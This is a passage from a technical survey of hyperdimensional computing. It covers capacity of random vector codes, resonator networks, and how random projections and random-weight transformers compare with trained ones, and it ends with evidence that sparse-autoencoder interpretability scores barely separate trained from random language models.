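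If a language model gives related features similar directions, and those features tend to be active together, their stray terms will add up instead of cancelling. The random-code formula would then underestimate the crosstalk.

### Pairs and sequences

The product of two independent random vectors of +1s and −1s is also a random vector of +1s and −1s. A record of *s* role-filler pairs therefore behaves much like a bundle of *s* items. A guarantee that covers every possible record is slightly weaker, because more combinations could fail. With 1,000 possible fillers and 10,000 components, Thomas and colleagues' bound covers records of 7 pairs.

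Querying a record usually means finding which of the *m* fillers belongs to a role, so the right filler only has to score higher than the others. On average it scores *d* higher than each of them, and the difference has a standard deviation of about √(2*sd*), so the average lead is √(*d*/(2*s*)) standard deviations. To score highest against 999 other fillers 99% of the time, the right filler needs an average lead of about 4.3 standard deviations, which allows roughly 275 pairs in 10,000 components.

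Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, showed that one formula of this kind covers most of the field's designs. When many items are stored, accuracy depends only on the number of possible symbols and the signal-to-noise ratio √(*d*/*s*), not on how the components are distributed. Their simulations matched the predicted curves for vectors of +1s and −1s with shuffling, Plate's convolution, complex-valued vectors and random rotation matrices. Replacing components with zeros did not change accuracy unless every component was zero, because it weakens signal and noise equally. Flipping each bit with probability *p* has about the same effect as multiplying the dimension by (1 − 2*p*)², so a vector with a tenth of its bits wrong can still hold 64% as much.

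More recent hardware results also fit the formula. Iwata, Srisuthep and Sunada (2026), in *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder*, made their codes by shining laser light through a disordered material and recording the speckle pattern. They stored bound pairs and looked up the values among about 10,000 vectors. The number of pairs they could retrieve with 99% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, as it does for ideal random codes. This held even when they sampled about ten times as many points as the pattern had independent grains, so the components need not be fully independent for the calculation to apply.

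Frady and colleagues' main case was a sequence, stored in a running sum that the network shuffles before it adds each new symbol. Early and late symbols are equally easy to recover. With 27 possible characters and 10,000 components, the theory gives about 440 of them at 99% accuracy. A network that keeps adding symbols eventually loses all of them together. To prevent this, it can shrink the running sum by a factor λ at each step, which gives the symbol from *K* steps ago a signal-to-noise ratio of

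λᴷ √(*d*(1 − λ²))

once the network has been running for a long time. With λ = 0.996, about the last 150 characters remain readable at 99% accuracy, however long the stream. Limiting how large each component can grow has a similar effect.

### What each operation costs

The bundle is the product of a random matrix and a list of 0s and 1s that marks which symbols are present. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) uses this to extend the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma to hypervectors and to prove how many components are enough for different tasks. In the table, δ is the allowed chance of failure and ε is the allowed relative error. Each entry omits a constant factor.

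| Stored in the vector | Task | Dimension that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Set of *s* symbols, rounded to ±1 | Test for one symbol | *s* log(*m*/δ) |
| *s* role-filler pairs, rounded to ±1 | Test for one pair | *s* log(*m*/δ) |
| Sequence of *L* sets, *s* symbols in all, rounded to ±1 | Test for one symbol at one position | *Ls* log(*Lm*/δ) |
| Set of any size, as an exact sum | Estimate its size | log(1/δ)/ε² |
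| *s* products of two vectors, as an exact sum | Estimate their number | log³(*s*/(εδ))/ε² |

Estimating the size of a set takes few dimensions because the squared length of the sum grows in proportion to the size, but comparing two sets takes many more. The dot product of two bundles of 100 symbols contains about 10,000 stray terms, which together have a standard deviation of 10,000 when *d* is 10,000. One shared symbol also contributes 10,000, so the estimated overlap is typically off by about one symbol. The dimension needed to count the shared symbols exactly therefore grows with the product of the two set sizes.

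The extra factor *L* for sequences arises because shuffled copies of the same vector are not independent, which complicates the proof. Frady and colleagues' simulations did not show this factor, so it probably comes from the method of proof.

Rounding each component of a large sum to +1 or −1 lowers the sum's cosine with each member by a factor of √(2/π), or 0.80. A rounded vector therefore needs about 1.57 times as many components to hold the same number of items. This increase is modest given that each component then takes only one bit, but only if the rounding happens once, after all the items have been added.

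### How noise builds up with depth

Suppose a system adds random vectors one at a time and rounds after each addition. Clarkson and colleagues prove that the result agrees with the first of *r* vectors in a fraction 1/2 + 1/2ʳ of its components. For ten vectors, this is a cosine of 1/512, or about 0.002. Two unrelated vectors of 10,000 components typically have a cosine about 0.01 away from zero, so the first vector is lost. If the system rounds only after the last addition, all ten keep a cosine of about 0.25 with the result.

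Nesting weakens a signal even without rounding. Suppose a record has five pairs, each filler is itself a record of five pairs, and so on, with different roles at each level. Multiplying out the brackets gives a flat sum of 5ʰ products, where *h* is the number of levels, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √(*d*/5ʰ). With 10,000 components and 1,000 possible symbols, unbinding one role after another almost always recovers the right symbol with up to three levels (125 products), about three times in four with four levels (625), and less than one time in ten with five (3,125).

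Cleaning up after each unbinding solves this, as it did for Plate's nested sentences. At each level, the noisy inner record has a cosine of about 0.45 with its clean version, far above chance, and the clean version replaces it before the next step, so noise never passes from one level to the next. But the clean-up memory must already contain every inner record, all 155 of them in the four-level structure. The top vector no longer has to hold the whole structure because it serves as an address for parts stored elsewhere.

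### Factoring a product when no part is known

Unbinding recovers one member of a pair only when the other is known. Sometimes a program has to factor a product without knowing any of its factors, for example when a vector represents an object as *shape* × *colour* × *position* and the program has to find all three. Four factors with 100 possible vectors each give 100 million combinations. Kent, Frady and colleagues calculate in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (2019) that a table of all the products, at 10,000 bits each, would take 125 gigabytes.

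A resonator network searches the combinations without listing them. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) introduced the method and used it to search a binary tree and to query a visual scene. The network keeps one guess per factor, and each guess starts as a rounded bundle of all the candidates for that factor. To improve its guess for the shape, it computes

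*q* = product × *colour guess* × *position guess*

The vector *q* contains a term for every combination of colour and position, weighted by how strongly the current guesses favour it. In the term for the correct combination, the colour and position cancel and leave the right shape. The other terms are noise. The network then takes the dot product of *q* with each known shape, adds up the shape vectors weighted by these scores, and rounds the sum to +1s and −1s. The new guess leans slightly towards the right shape, which makes the next guess for the colour less noisy, and the network keeps updating each factor in turn. At the end, an ordinary clean-up picks the nearest known vector for each factor.

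Kent and colleagues measured the largest number of combinations for which a method finds at least 99% of the factors, limiting resonator networks to one update for every 1,000 combinations. This maximum was about 100 times higher for resonator networks than for six optimisation algorithms, and it grew with the square of the dimension. The optimisation algorithms always settle on an answer, but often a wrong one. A resonator network sometimes cycles or wanders without settling, but this is rare when the problem is well within its capacity, and any answer it settles on is then almost always right.

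How fast the capacity grows is less certain. Iwata and colleagues fitted 14.5 × *d*^1.53 for random codes and three factors, which gives about 19 million combinations at 10,000 components, or about 270 candidates per factor. Multiplying the dimension by ten would raise the capacity 34-fold on this fit and 100-fold under a square law. Both results come from simulations, and Kent and colleagues tried without success to derive theirs mathematically. *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations* (2024) reports that versions that use noise always had a higher capacity and needed fewer iterations than the basic network. A plausible reason is that noise knocks the search out of cycles.

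### What randomness costs

A hypervector stores data less efficiently than an ordinary list. A vector of 10,000 components, rounded to one bit each, holds about 175 values at 99% accuracy if each value has 1,000 possibilities. A list of the same values would take about 1,750 bits. Frady and colleagues calculate that an exact sum can yield at most nearly 0.4 bits of information per component with 27 symbols, and over 0.5 with many more. Plate's earlier approximation gives an estimate of 0.11 for 27 symbols. The maximum occurs when the vector holds so many values that many individual readouts are wrong. Each component of an exact sum also takes several bits to store.

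Part of this waste comes from the type of component. Angioli, Kymn and colleagues (2025) tested codes much like Yu and colleagues' richer ones in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations*. Each component is one of *r* equally spaced points on a circle, and *r* = 2 gives the ordinary binary code. Bundling adds the points at each position as arrows and rounds the total to the nearest of the *r* directions. Angioli and colleagues stored sequences of 10 to 400 symbols in vectors of 500 components, with 4, 8 or 16 directions. On average, decoding accuracy was 25.5% better than with binary codes and 7.6% better than with exact sums of +1s and −1s in 32-bit integers.

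Circular codes are more accurate than exact sums because an arrow has two coordinates where an integer has one, so each component stores more. Complex-valued vectors, which allow any direction on the circle, were slightly more accurate than the circular codes, and Schlegel and colleagues found them among the best for bundling, along with sparse binary codes. But complex-valued vectors used 128 bits per component and stored the least information per bit of memory, while circular codes with few directions stored the most.

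A better readout can also recover more items without changing the codes. The usual lookup treats all the other stored items as noise, even though the vectors that could be causing that noise are known. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (2023) examines methods that use this information. One decodes the item it is most confident about, subtracts that item's vector and continues with the rest. If the decoded item is right, subtracting it removes all of its crosstalk, so once 100 items have been correctly decoded and subtracted, a bundle of 300 is as easy to read as a bundle of 200. Another method looks for a small set of symbols that together account for the whole vector. The paper finds that combining the two works especially well. A simple lookup therefore underestimates how much a vector built from random codes can store.

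If there are no more symbols than components, all the codes can be orthogonal, which eliminates crosstalk. A thousand orthogonal codes in 10,000 dimensions can represent any subset of the thousand symbols without error. But binding 20 roles with 1,000 fillers gives 20,000 possible products, too many to be orthogonal in 10,000 dimensions. Some orthogonal codes are also unusable for binding by multiplication. In the Walsh codes, a standard family of orthogonal vectors of +1s and −1s, the product of any two members is another member, so *capital* × *Paris* could be the same vector as *euro*. Random codes avoid such coincidences without any planning.

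Under a bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974, when there are more codes than dimensions, the average squared cosine between *m* different codes in *d* dimensions can't be lower than (*m* − *d*)/(*d*(*m* − 1)). For random codes it is 1/*d*. With twice as many codes as dimensions, the best possible design has half the crosstalk variance of a random one and could hold about twice as many items under the simple lookup. With ten times as many codes as dimensions, the gain is at most about 10%, so random codes are close to optimal on average once the codes greatly outnumber the dimensions.

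A guarantee that covers every set requires many more components. Kerdock codes, from the theory of error correction, provide more than eight million vectors of 4,096 components in which the cosine between any two never exceeds 1/64. By Thomas and colleagues' rule, these vectors can represent any set of up to about 32 items, while the bound for the same number of random codes covers sets of only 3.

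Learned codes appear to face the same limit as designed ones. Frady and colleagues used gradient descent to train both the codes and the readout of a network with 1,000 components, while keeping its random rotation matrix fixed. The network had to recall symbols from random sequences of up to 500 symbols. Its accuracy rose to the theoretical curve for random codes but never exceeded it, and very long training sometimes made it worse. This is expected from the Welch bound. If the task used their usual 27 symbols, it had 13,500 symbol-position pairs, so the best possible codes would reduce the crosstalk variance by only about 7%.

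But the sequences in that experiment were random, so training had no regularities to exploit. In English text, *q* is nearly always followed by *u*, and a code that used this fact wouldn't need to store the *u*.

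## How far untrained representations match trained ones

Images, sentences and molecules have regularities that random sequences lack, so they are a better test of what training adds. The results depend on which part of a system is random: the codes for raw data, a projection of features from a trained network, or a network's inner weights.

### Random codes for raw data

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is the closest thing this literature has to a shared benchmark. A system can encode each image with a random projection and add up the codes for each digit in one pass to form a prototype. Because the projection is linear, each prototype is the projection of the summed images, so the system does about as well as comparing a new image with the average image of each digit, which gets about 82% right. Retraining, which corrects the prototypes after each mistake, can turn the system into any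 linear classifier, and the best linear classifiers on raw pixels reach about 92%. Going beyond that takes a nonlinear encoding or learned features.

For comparison, *Element-wise Modulation of Random Matrices for Efficient Neural Layers* (Szorc, 2025) gives the accuracy of an ordinary trained network with three layers of weights.

| System | What it fits to the data | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
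| Average image of each digit | Ten averages | about 82% |
| Best binary hyperdimensional system before Yu and colleagues | Class vectors | 89% |
| Linear classifier on pixels | 7,850 weights | about 92% |
| Yu and colleagues' richer codes | Class vectors | about 96.6% |
| Ordinary network (Szorc) | 535,818 weights | 97.8% |
| Classifier with a Gaussian kernel | Weights on training examples | about 98.6% |

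The older binary systems did worse than a linear classifier. Yu and colleagues closed most of the gap to the trained network by building a Gaussian kernel on the pixels into their codes. However, the last row shows that this kernel works very well on MNIST, so the benchmark is an easy test of fixed representations.

Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, compared a random projection with learned codes without training a classifier on top. Every code had 1,024 bits in 16 groups of 64, with one active bit per group. The random method multiplied the image by a random matrix and activated the bit with the largest output in each group. They measured how often an image's 30 nearest neighbours showed the same digit. Only one method consistently beat the raw pixels, a trained one in which each group learned the typical patterns in one patch of the image, with the patches concentrated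 near the centre. Dictionary learning, another trained method, did clearly worse than the pixels, probably because the conversion to binary destroyed much of what it had learned.

The random projection separated the digits poorly and used its bits unevenly. A likely reason is that all the digits share a dark border and a brighter centre, so the same random direction wins its group for many different digits. Ramos and colleagues used only 1,000 images, and they trained and evaluated the codes on the same ones.

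Hyperdimensional classifiers are often promoted more for speed and energy efficiency than for accuracy. In their review *Classification using Hyperdimensional Computing*, Ge and Parhi (2020) claim fast learning, high energy efficiency and "acceptable accuracy", and recommend the method for small connected devices.

### Random codes for molecules

Random codes have done better in chemistry. A molecular fingerprint is a fixed-length vector computed from a molecule's structure and used to predict properties such as solubility. The standard Morgan fingerprint hashes each small fragment of the molecule to a bit, so unrelated fragments can share a bit.

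*Hyper-Dimensional Fingerprints as Molecular Representations* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hashing with binding and bundling. Each atom starts as three vectors bound by Plate's circular convolution, which represent its chemical element, the number of hydrogens attached to it and the number of its bonds to other heavy atoms. The element vectors are random. For each count, the method scales the phases of a random vector's Fourier components in proportion to the count, so similar counts get similar vectors. Each round then binds every atom's vector to the sum of its neighbours' vectors, so after two rounds an atom's vector reflects everything up to two bonds away. The fingerprint is the sum of the atom vectors from all rounds, plus vectors for the molecule's size and diameter.

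Training starts only after the fingerprint is computed, when an ordinary neural network learns to predict a property from it. When every fingerprint had 2,048 components and the same kind of predictor, the hyperdimensional one had the lowest error on 10 of 17 properties. On average its error was 9% above the best result for each property, compared with 75% for the next most consistent fingerprint and 153% for the Morgan fingerprint. The largest gains were on energies, which depend strongly on how many atoms of each kind a molecule has. On a set of 134,000 small molecules, its error in internal energy was 0.52 hartree, compared with 7.35 for the Morgan fingerprint. The hyperdimensional fingerprint did worst of all five on one property of solar-cell materials, for which there were only 176 molecules.

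The comparison leaves out graph neural networks, which learn their features from the same atoms and bonds, so it shows that the algebra is better than hashing but not whether it matches learned features. People also chose which facts about each atom to encode.

The method also has a limit that longer vectors can't remove. Teufel and colleagues prove that, apart from the diameter, their fingerprints can distinguish only molecules that a simple relabelling test can. The test repeatedly gives each atom a new label based on its own label and those of its neighbours. Many graph neural networks are limited by the same test. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbon atoms and the same diameter, and the test can't distinguish them, so they get identical fingerprints at any length.

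### Random projections of trained features

Photographs are harder. Arockiaraj, Parikh and Prasanna (2026) acknowledge in *ImageHD* that hyperdimensional computing still lags behind deep networks on complex visual tasks. ImageHD is a chip design for devices that keep learning from a stream of images. A small pre-trained network, MobileNetV2, first turns each image into a list of features. The system then encodes the features as a binary hypervector using position-ID encoding and compares it with stored cluster vectors. It adds the image to the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.

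The trained network therefore supplies the visual features, but the accuracy is still low. The system never sees labels, so the evaluation matches its clusters to the true classes in the way that gives the highest accuracy. That accuracy was 27% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and 19% on CORe50, which has 50 classes. Guessing would give 10% and 2%.

The main claim is about speed and energy. On CORe50 the chip took 0.48 milliseconds and used 1.8 millijoules per image, compared with 2.3 milliseconds and 185 millijoules on a workstation graphics processor. But both ran the same algorithm, including the neural network, so the gain comes from the chip design and is little evidence of what hypervectors contribute. Arockiaraj and colleagues also rounded the network's numbers to 8 bits and found no loss of clustering accuracy, though another measure of cluster quality fell.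 They credit the noise tolerance of hypervectors, but they didn't report testing the rounded network with a different classifier, which might have done just as well.

In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) measured more directly how much of a trained representation a random projection preserves. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network that computes 2,048 features, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They then froze the network and used a random matrix to reduce the features to 512 numbers. A linear classifier trained on those numbers scored 81.20%, compared with 80.56% when they also trained the matrix, starting from the same random values.

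The difference is 64 of the 10,000 test images, from a single random seed. The learned projection scored higher with 256 numbers (80.96%) than with 512, which suggests that chance or imperfect training lowered the 512 result. It was slightly ahead of the frozen projection at 256 and 128 numbers. The full features scored 82.40%, and principal component analysis, which fits the projection to the data, scored 81.30% with 512 numbers.

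Learning the projection adds little here, because a linear classifier on the projected numbers is still a linear classifier on the original 2,048 features. With a trainable matrix, the classifier can end up with any weights on those features for its 100 classes, while a frozen matrix restricts the weights to a random 512-dimensional subspace. That restriction lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the features must be highly redundant.

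The redundancy comes from training. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov cite the finding that, late in training, images of the same class have nearly the same features, so each class shrinks towards a point. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss formula, 221 dimensions are enough to keep the squared distances between 100 such points within 50% of their original values. With fewer classes, the projection can be smaller. For a language network that sorts pairs of sentences into three classes, reducing 768 features to 64 lowered its score by 0.1 points.

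ResNet-50 had already learned to separate these 100 classes before the projection, so this result is not evidence that random features can replace learned ones. A random projection of raw pixels would have preserved their geometry just as faithfully, but that geometry is much less useful. The result also covers only the last layer of networks with few classes. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov note that a language model, which chooses among far more tokens than it has dimensions, might lose information it needs.

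### Layers built from random matrices

Szorc's network layer multiplies each input by a trainable number, mixes the results with a fixed random matrix, and then scales and shifts each output with more trainable numbers. An ordinary layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about 2.1 million trainable weights, while his has 4,096. The random mixing still takes as much arithmetic as an ordinary layer unless the matrix has a special structure, so his layer mainly saves memory.

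When Szorc replaced every layer of the MNIST network, the number of trainable parameters fell from 535,818 to 3,108 and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 91.7%. That is about the accuracy of a linear classifier on raw pixels, but a similarly small network that compressed each image to four numbers scored only 56% on average, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the random layers scored 83.8% and the ordinary network 89.3%.

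The result changed when the random layers came after a trained convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they scored 87.4%, against 86.2% for ordinary final layers. On a harder set with 200 classes they scored 47.4% against 45.8%, though in a single run. In that run the ordinary layers fitted the training images better and the test images worse, a sign of overfitting. So random layers were good enough to combine features the network had already learned, but lost about six points when they had to produce the features themselves.

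### Random inner weights

People have long known that networks with random inner weights can do well on images. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, recount that Kevin Jarrett and colleagues trained only a linear readout on a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, and it performed about as well as fully trained networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so its design builds in the fact that the same pattern can appear anywhere, which a random projection of the whole image lacks.

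Researchers later found subnetworks inside large random networks that are about as accurate as the full network after training. They never adjusted the weights, but they used the training data to choose which ones to keep. Choosing whether to keep each of a million weights can store up to a million bits of information, so this selection is a form of training.

Zhong and Andreas tested transformers. They froze the random weights of every attention and neuron layer and trained only the vectors for the input tokens and positions (the embeddings) and the output layer (the unembedding) that turns the final vector into predictions. Their four tasks were:

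- Modular addition: adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199.
- Retrieval: reading up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and returning the value for one marker.
- Decimal addition: adding two ten-digit numbers.
- Parentheses: deciding whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

The networks had two layers. The scores are medians over ten random starts.

| Task | Embeddings and output trained, width 1,024 | Only output trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output trained, width 16 | Everything trained, width 16 |
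|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the first column don't come from memorisation. For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas held back 5% of the possible sums (about 1,980) from training, and the network got all of them right. High scores on parentheses mean less, because a transformer whose attention simply added up everything before the current position reached 97% on that task, compared with 18% on retrieval and 26% on decimal addition.

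In retrieval, trained embeddings can make random attention useful. An attention head scores a match as *q* · *Mk*, where *q* and *k* are vectors from two positions and *M* is the fixed product of its random query and key matrices. Training can't change *M*, but it can move the embedding of the token that asks for a marker towards *Mk* for that marker. The right match then scores about |*Mk*|², and other markers score close to zero because they are nearly orthogonal. Zhong and Andreas found the same two-step pattern in these networks as in trained ones. Each value first attends to its marker, and the query then attends to the value with the matching marker. In modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around a circle like the hours on a clock, so adding a number is a rotation and large sums wrap around.

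Familiar structure in a network therefore does not prove that training put it into the inner weights. The 2025 paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises a related problem for sparse autoencoders.

### What the embeddings learned

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some abilities are present in a transformer before training and need only a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. For modular addition, training adjusted about 204,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network. But networks with only the output trained, which is the random-features set-up, did no better than guessing on new sums. The same kind of random layers succeeded once training had arranged the representations of the numbers being added in a circle.

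The encoding of the inputs can account for most of the solution to a task. An adding machine can multiply if someone enters logarithms and converts the total back, but the knowledge of multiplication is in the table of logarithms. The random layers do contribute, because they have to respond to the encoded inputs in a usable way, but saying that the random network could already add is too strong.

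A prompt can also supply the information that an untrained network lacks. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, a 2026 paper, proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights, including its embeddings and output layer, reproduce a kernel estimator. A kernel estimator predicts a weighted average of known answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new one.

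In Zhong and Andreas's explanation, which they call subspace selection, training moves the embeddings into a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute something close to the target. In the modular addition network, the top ten of 1,024 directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings and 45% after the second layer. The ten most variable neurons accounted for about 3%, so the computation was not confined to a few neurons. In fully trained networks the variation was spread over more directions, with 42% and 14% in the top ten.

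These tasks need very few dimensions. Zhong and Andreas show that a two-layer transformer with six dimensions between its layers can do modular addition. When the layers stay fixed, training can only select among the network's small subspaces, and there are an enormous number of these at width 1,024 but hardly any at width 16. Full training can also change what the layers compute, which is why the fully trained network of width 16 could still do modular addition.

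### Where random weights fall behind

To test this explanation, Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings and output layers of random transformers to imitate other, smaller transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. With enough width, a random network can therefore do small computations, but the width it needs grows quickly as the computation uses more dimensions.

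Memorisation is harder still, because there is no rule to find. The task assigned one of 512 answers at random to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, which is 9 bits per pair. With two layers of width 128, the fully trained network memorised 80.54% of the pairs and the one with random inner weights 4.53%. The network with random inner weights had 40% as many trainable numbers, but that explains only part of the gap. At the fully trained network's 2.88 bits per trainable number, it would have memorised about 32% of the pairs, but it stored 0.41 bits per number.

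Language needs both rules and a large store of facts. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 when fully trained. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 14 and four equally likely tokens, respectively. A fully trained network of width 32 with 0.7 million weights did about as well as the random one. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they made little sense. Random networks with four layers did slightly worse than those with two.

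Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, link this problem with depth to a collapse in which the internal vectors become too alike as they pass through random layers. They also asked which weights can stay random when the rest are trained. In one version they froze the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights between positions, and in another they froze the neuron layers. A third version, MixiT, replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that is the same for every text.

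| Test | Everything trained | Queries and keys random | Neuron layers random | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Memorisation | 100% | 69% | 19% | 67% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | not reported | 92.6% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16 | 22 | not reported | 42 |

Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. Retrieval requires attention weights that change with the input, which a fixed mixture can't provide. Judging whether a review is positive doesn't require this, and neither does decimal addition, on which MixiT scored 100%.

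Random queries and keys work nearly as well as trained ones. On a second set of texts, taken from educational web pages, the model with random queries and keys had a perplexity of 24, compared with 21 for full training. They work well because they are random projections of a learned residual stream, so training can still shape the vectors being projected, as it shaped the embeddings in Zhong and Andreas's networks.

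Random neuron layers did the most harm on memorisation, where the network that had them memorised only 19% of the pairs. It had half as many trainable weights as the full network, but at the full network's rate of storage per trainable weight it would still have memorised about 50%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the neuron layers, together with attention, do much of the storing. Arbitrary facts have to be stored in trainable weights, and the embeddings and attention could not make up for the fixed neuron layers.

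## Interpretable features in networks with random weights

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in trained networks, also find features in transformers whose weights are all random. By the usual scores, these features are often about as easy to explain as those in trained transformers. This is surprising because transformers with random inner weights stored few facts and wrote stories that made little sense. Examining the features shows that the result supports random representations less than it seems to.

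### Learning the codes from the bundles

A hyperdimensional program can take a bundle apart because it has a list of the codes that might be in it. People who study a trained network have only its activation vectors. If these are bundles of features in superposition, nobody knows the codes, and a sparse autoencoder tries to work them out from a large sample of vectors. It approximates each vector *x* as

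*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a fixed offset, each *dᵢ* is a direction of length 1, and *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* in this particular vector. The list of directions is the decoder. An encoder computes the strengths as *fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · (*x* − *b*) + *cᵢ*), so a feature is inactive unless *x* points far enough along *wᵢ*.

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared difference between *x* and its approximation, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Some newer versions, called TopK, instead keep only the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

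*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and up to 131,072 directions. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum of directions, and only the sparsity requirement narrows the choice. The training objective doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful or whether the network uses them.

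There are too many features (131,072) to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models. One model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes an explanation, such as "words about security". A model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. In the "detection" test, it picks out the passages that activate the feature. In the "fuzzing" test, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

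### Ordinary autoencoders on random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Thomas Heap and three colleagues, tested whether these scores depend on training. It compared five versions of each of several Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
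| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | The same |
| Initial weights | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Noise control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at many layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the stream had dimensions, with 32 active at once. They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

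In the largest model, the trained version and the three random versions had overlapping fuzzing scores, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random versions about as well as those of the trained version. In the smallest models the random versions scored lower, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results.

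Heap and colleagues also trained a tiny autoencoder, with only two features per dimension and four active at once, on the one-billion-weight model. Its reconstructions were much worse, but its features got similar scores. The score measures how easily someone can describe a feature, so a dictionary can score well while missing most of what is in the activations.

### Most of the features are single tokens

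Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained from random networks, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. This entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In the trained models, it rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was lower and did not rise in the same way.

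The noise control had high entropy at every layer, but its features were active on many unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

Heap and colleagues show three sample features for each version of the largest model. Each of the nine features from the random versions is active on a single token in its top examples, such as *papers*, *small* or *Fest*. By contrast, a feature from layer 8 of the trained model is active on both *Development* and *Authority* in passages about economic development. The explanations are sometimes wrong. For example, one feature from a random version is active on *Stark* in passages about Starkville and Tony Stark, but its explanation describes people with authority over something.

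Single-token features are unsurprising in random networks because the token's embedding is part of the residual stream at every layer. When the embeddings are random, each token has an arbitrary code that is the same wherever the token occurs, like the letters in Kanerva's language program. The autoencoder for the largest model has 262,144 features, about five for each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough to learn the codes. The autoencoder for the smallest model has 32,768, fewer than the number of tokens, which may be why the random versions did worse at that size.

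Defenders of sparse autoencoders made much the same point in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring, since "active on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to write and check, and a dictionary full of such features scores well. One of them had found a feature in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and argued that no autoencoder would find it in a random model. Heap and colleagues don't dispute that autoencoders learn more from trained models, but claim that high average scores don't prove it.

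### Does a random network preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why the activations of a random network can be written as sparse sums. One is that the input is already sparse and the network preserves this. Suppose *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and the columns of *D* are the feature directions. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives

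*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

A linear layer changes the feature directions but not the list *z*, so the same features stay active whether its weights are trained or random. An autoencoder can search for the new directions in the same way as the old ones.

The other possibility is that random networks make their inputs sparser, or create sparse structure where there was none. To test this, Heap and colleagues made toy data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. As expected, autoencoders could represent the toy data much more sparsely than the noise. The researchers then passed both datasets through a small random ReLU network with one hidden layer. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, so the network's outputs were fairly sparse even when its input was noise.

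This is plausible because such a network's output, like an autoencoder's approximation, is a sum of fixed directions, one per hidden neuron, each multiplied by the output of a ReLU. Each ReLU is zero for only about half of all random inputs, so the sum has far more active terms than an autoencoder's. Word vectors also became easier to write as sparse sums after passing through a random network.

Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is larger in transformers, but their noise control suggests that high explanation scores require something in the text to survive in the activations. A direction that the network creates from noise has no connection with the text, so nobody can explain it by pointing to words. Consistent token codes are enough for high scores, though a random network's own sparsity could still help the autoencoder reconstruct the activations. This reasoning isn't conclusive,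 because the control used trained weights instead of random ones.

### One-layer and chess models

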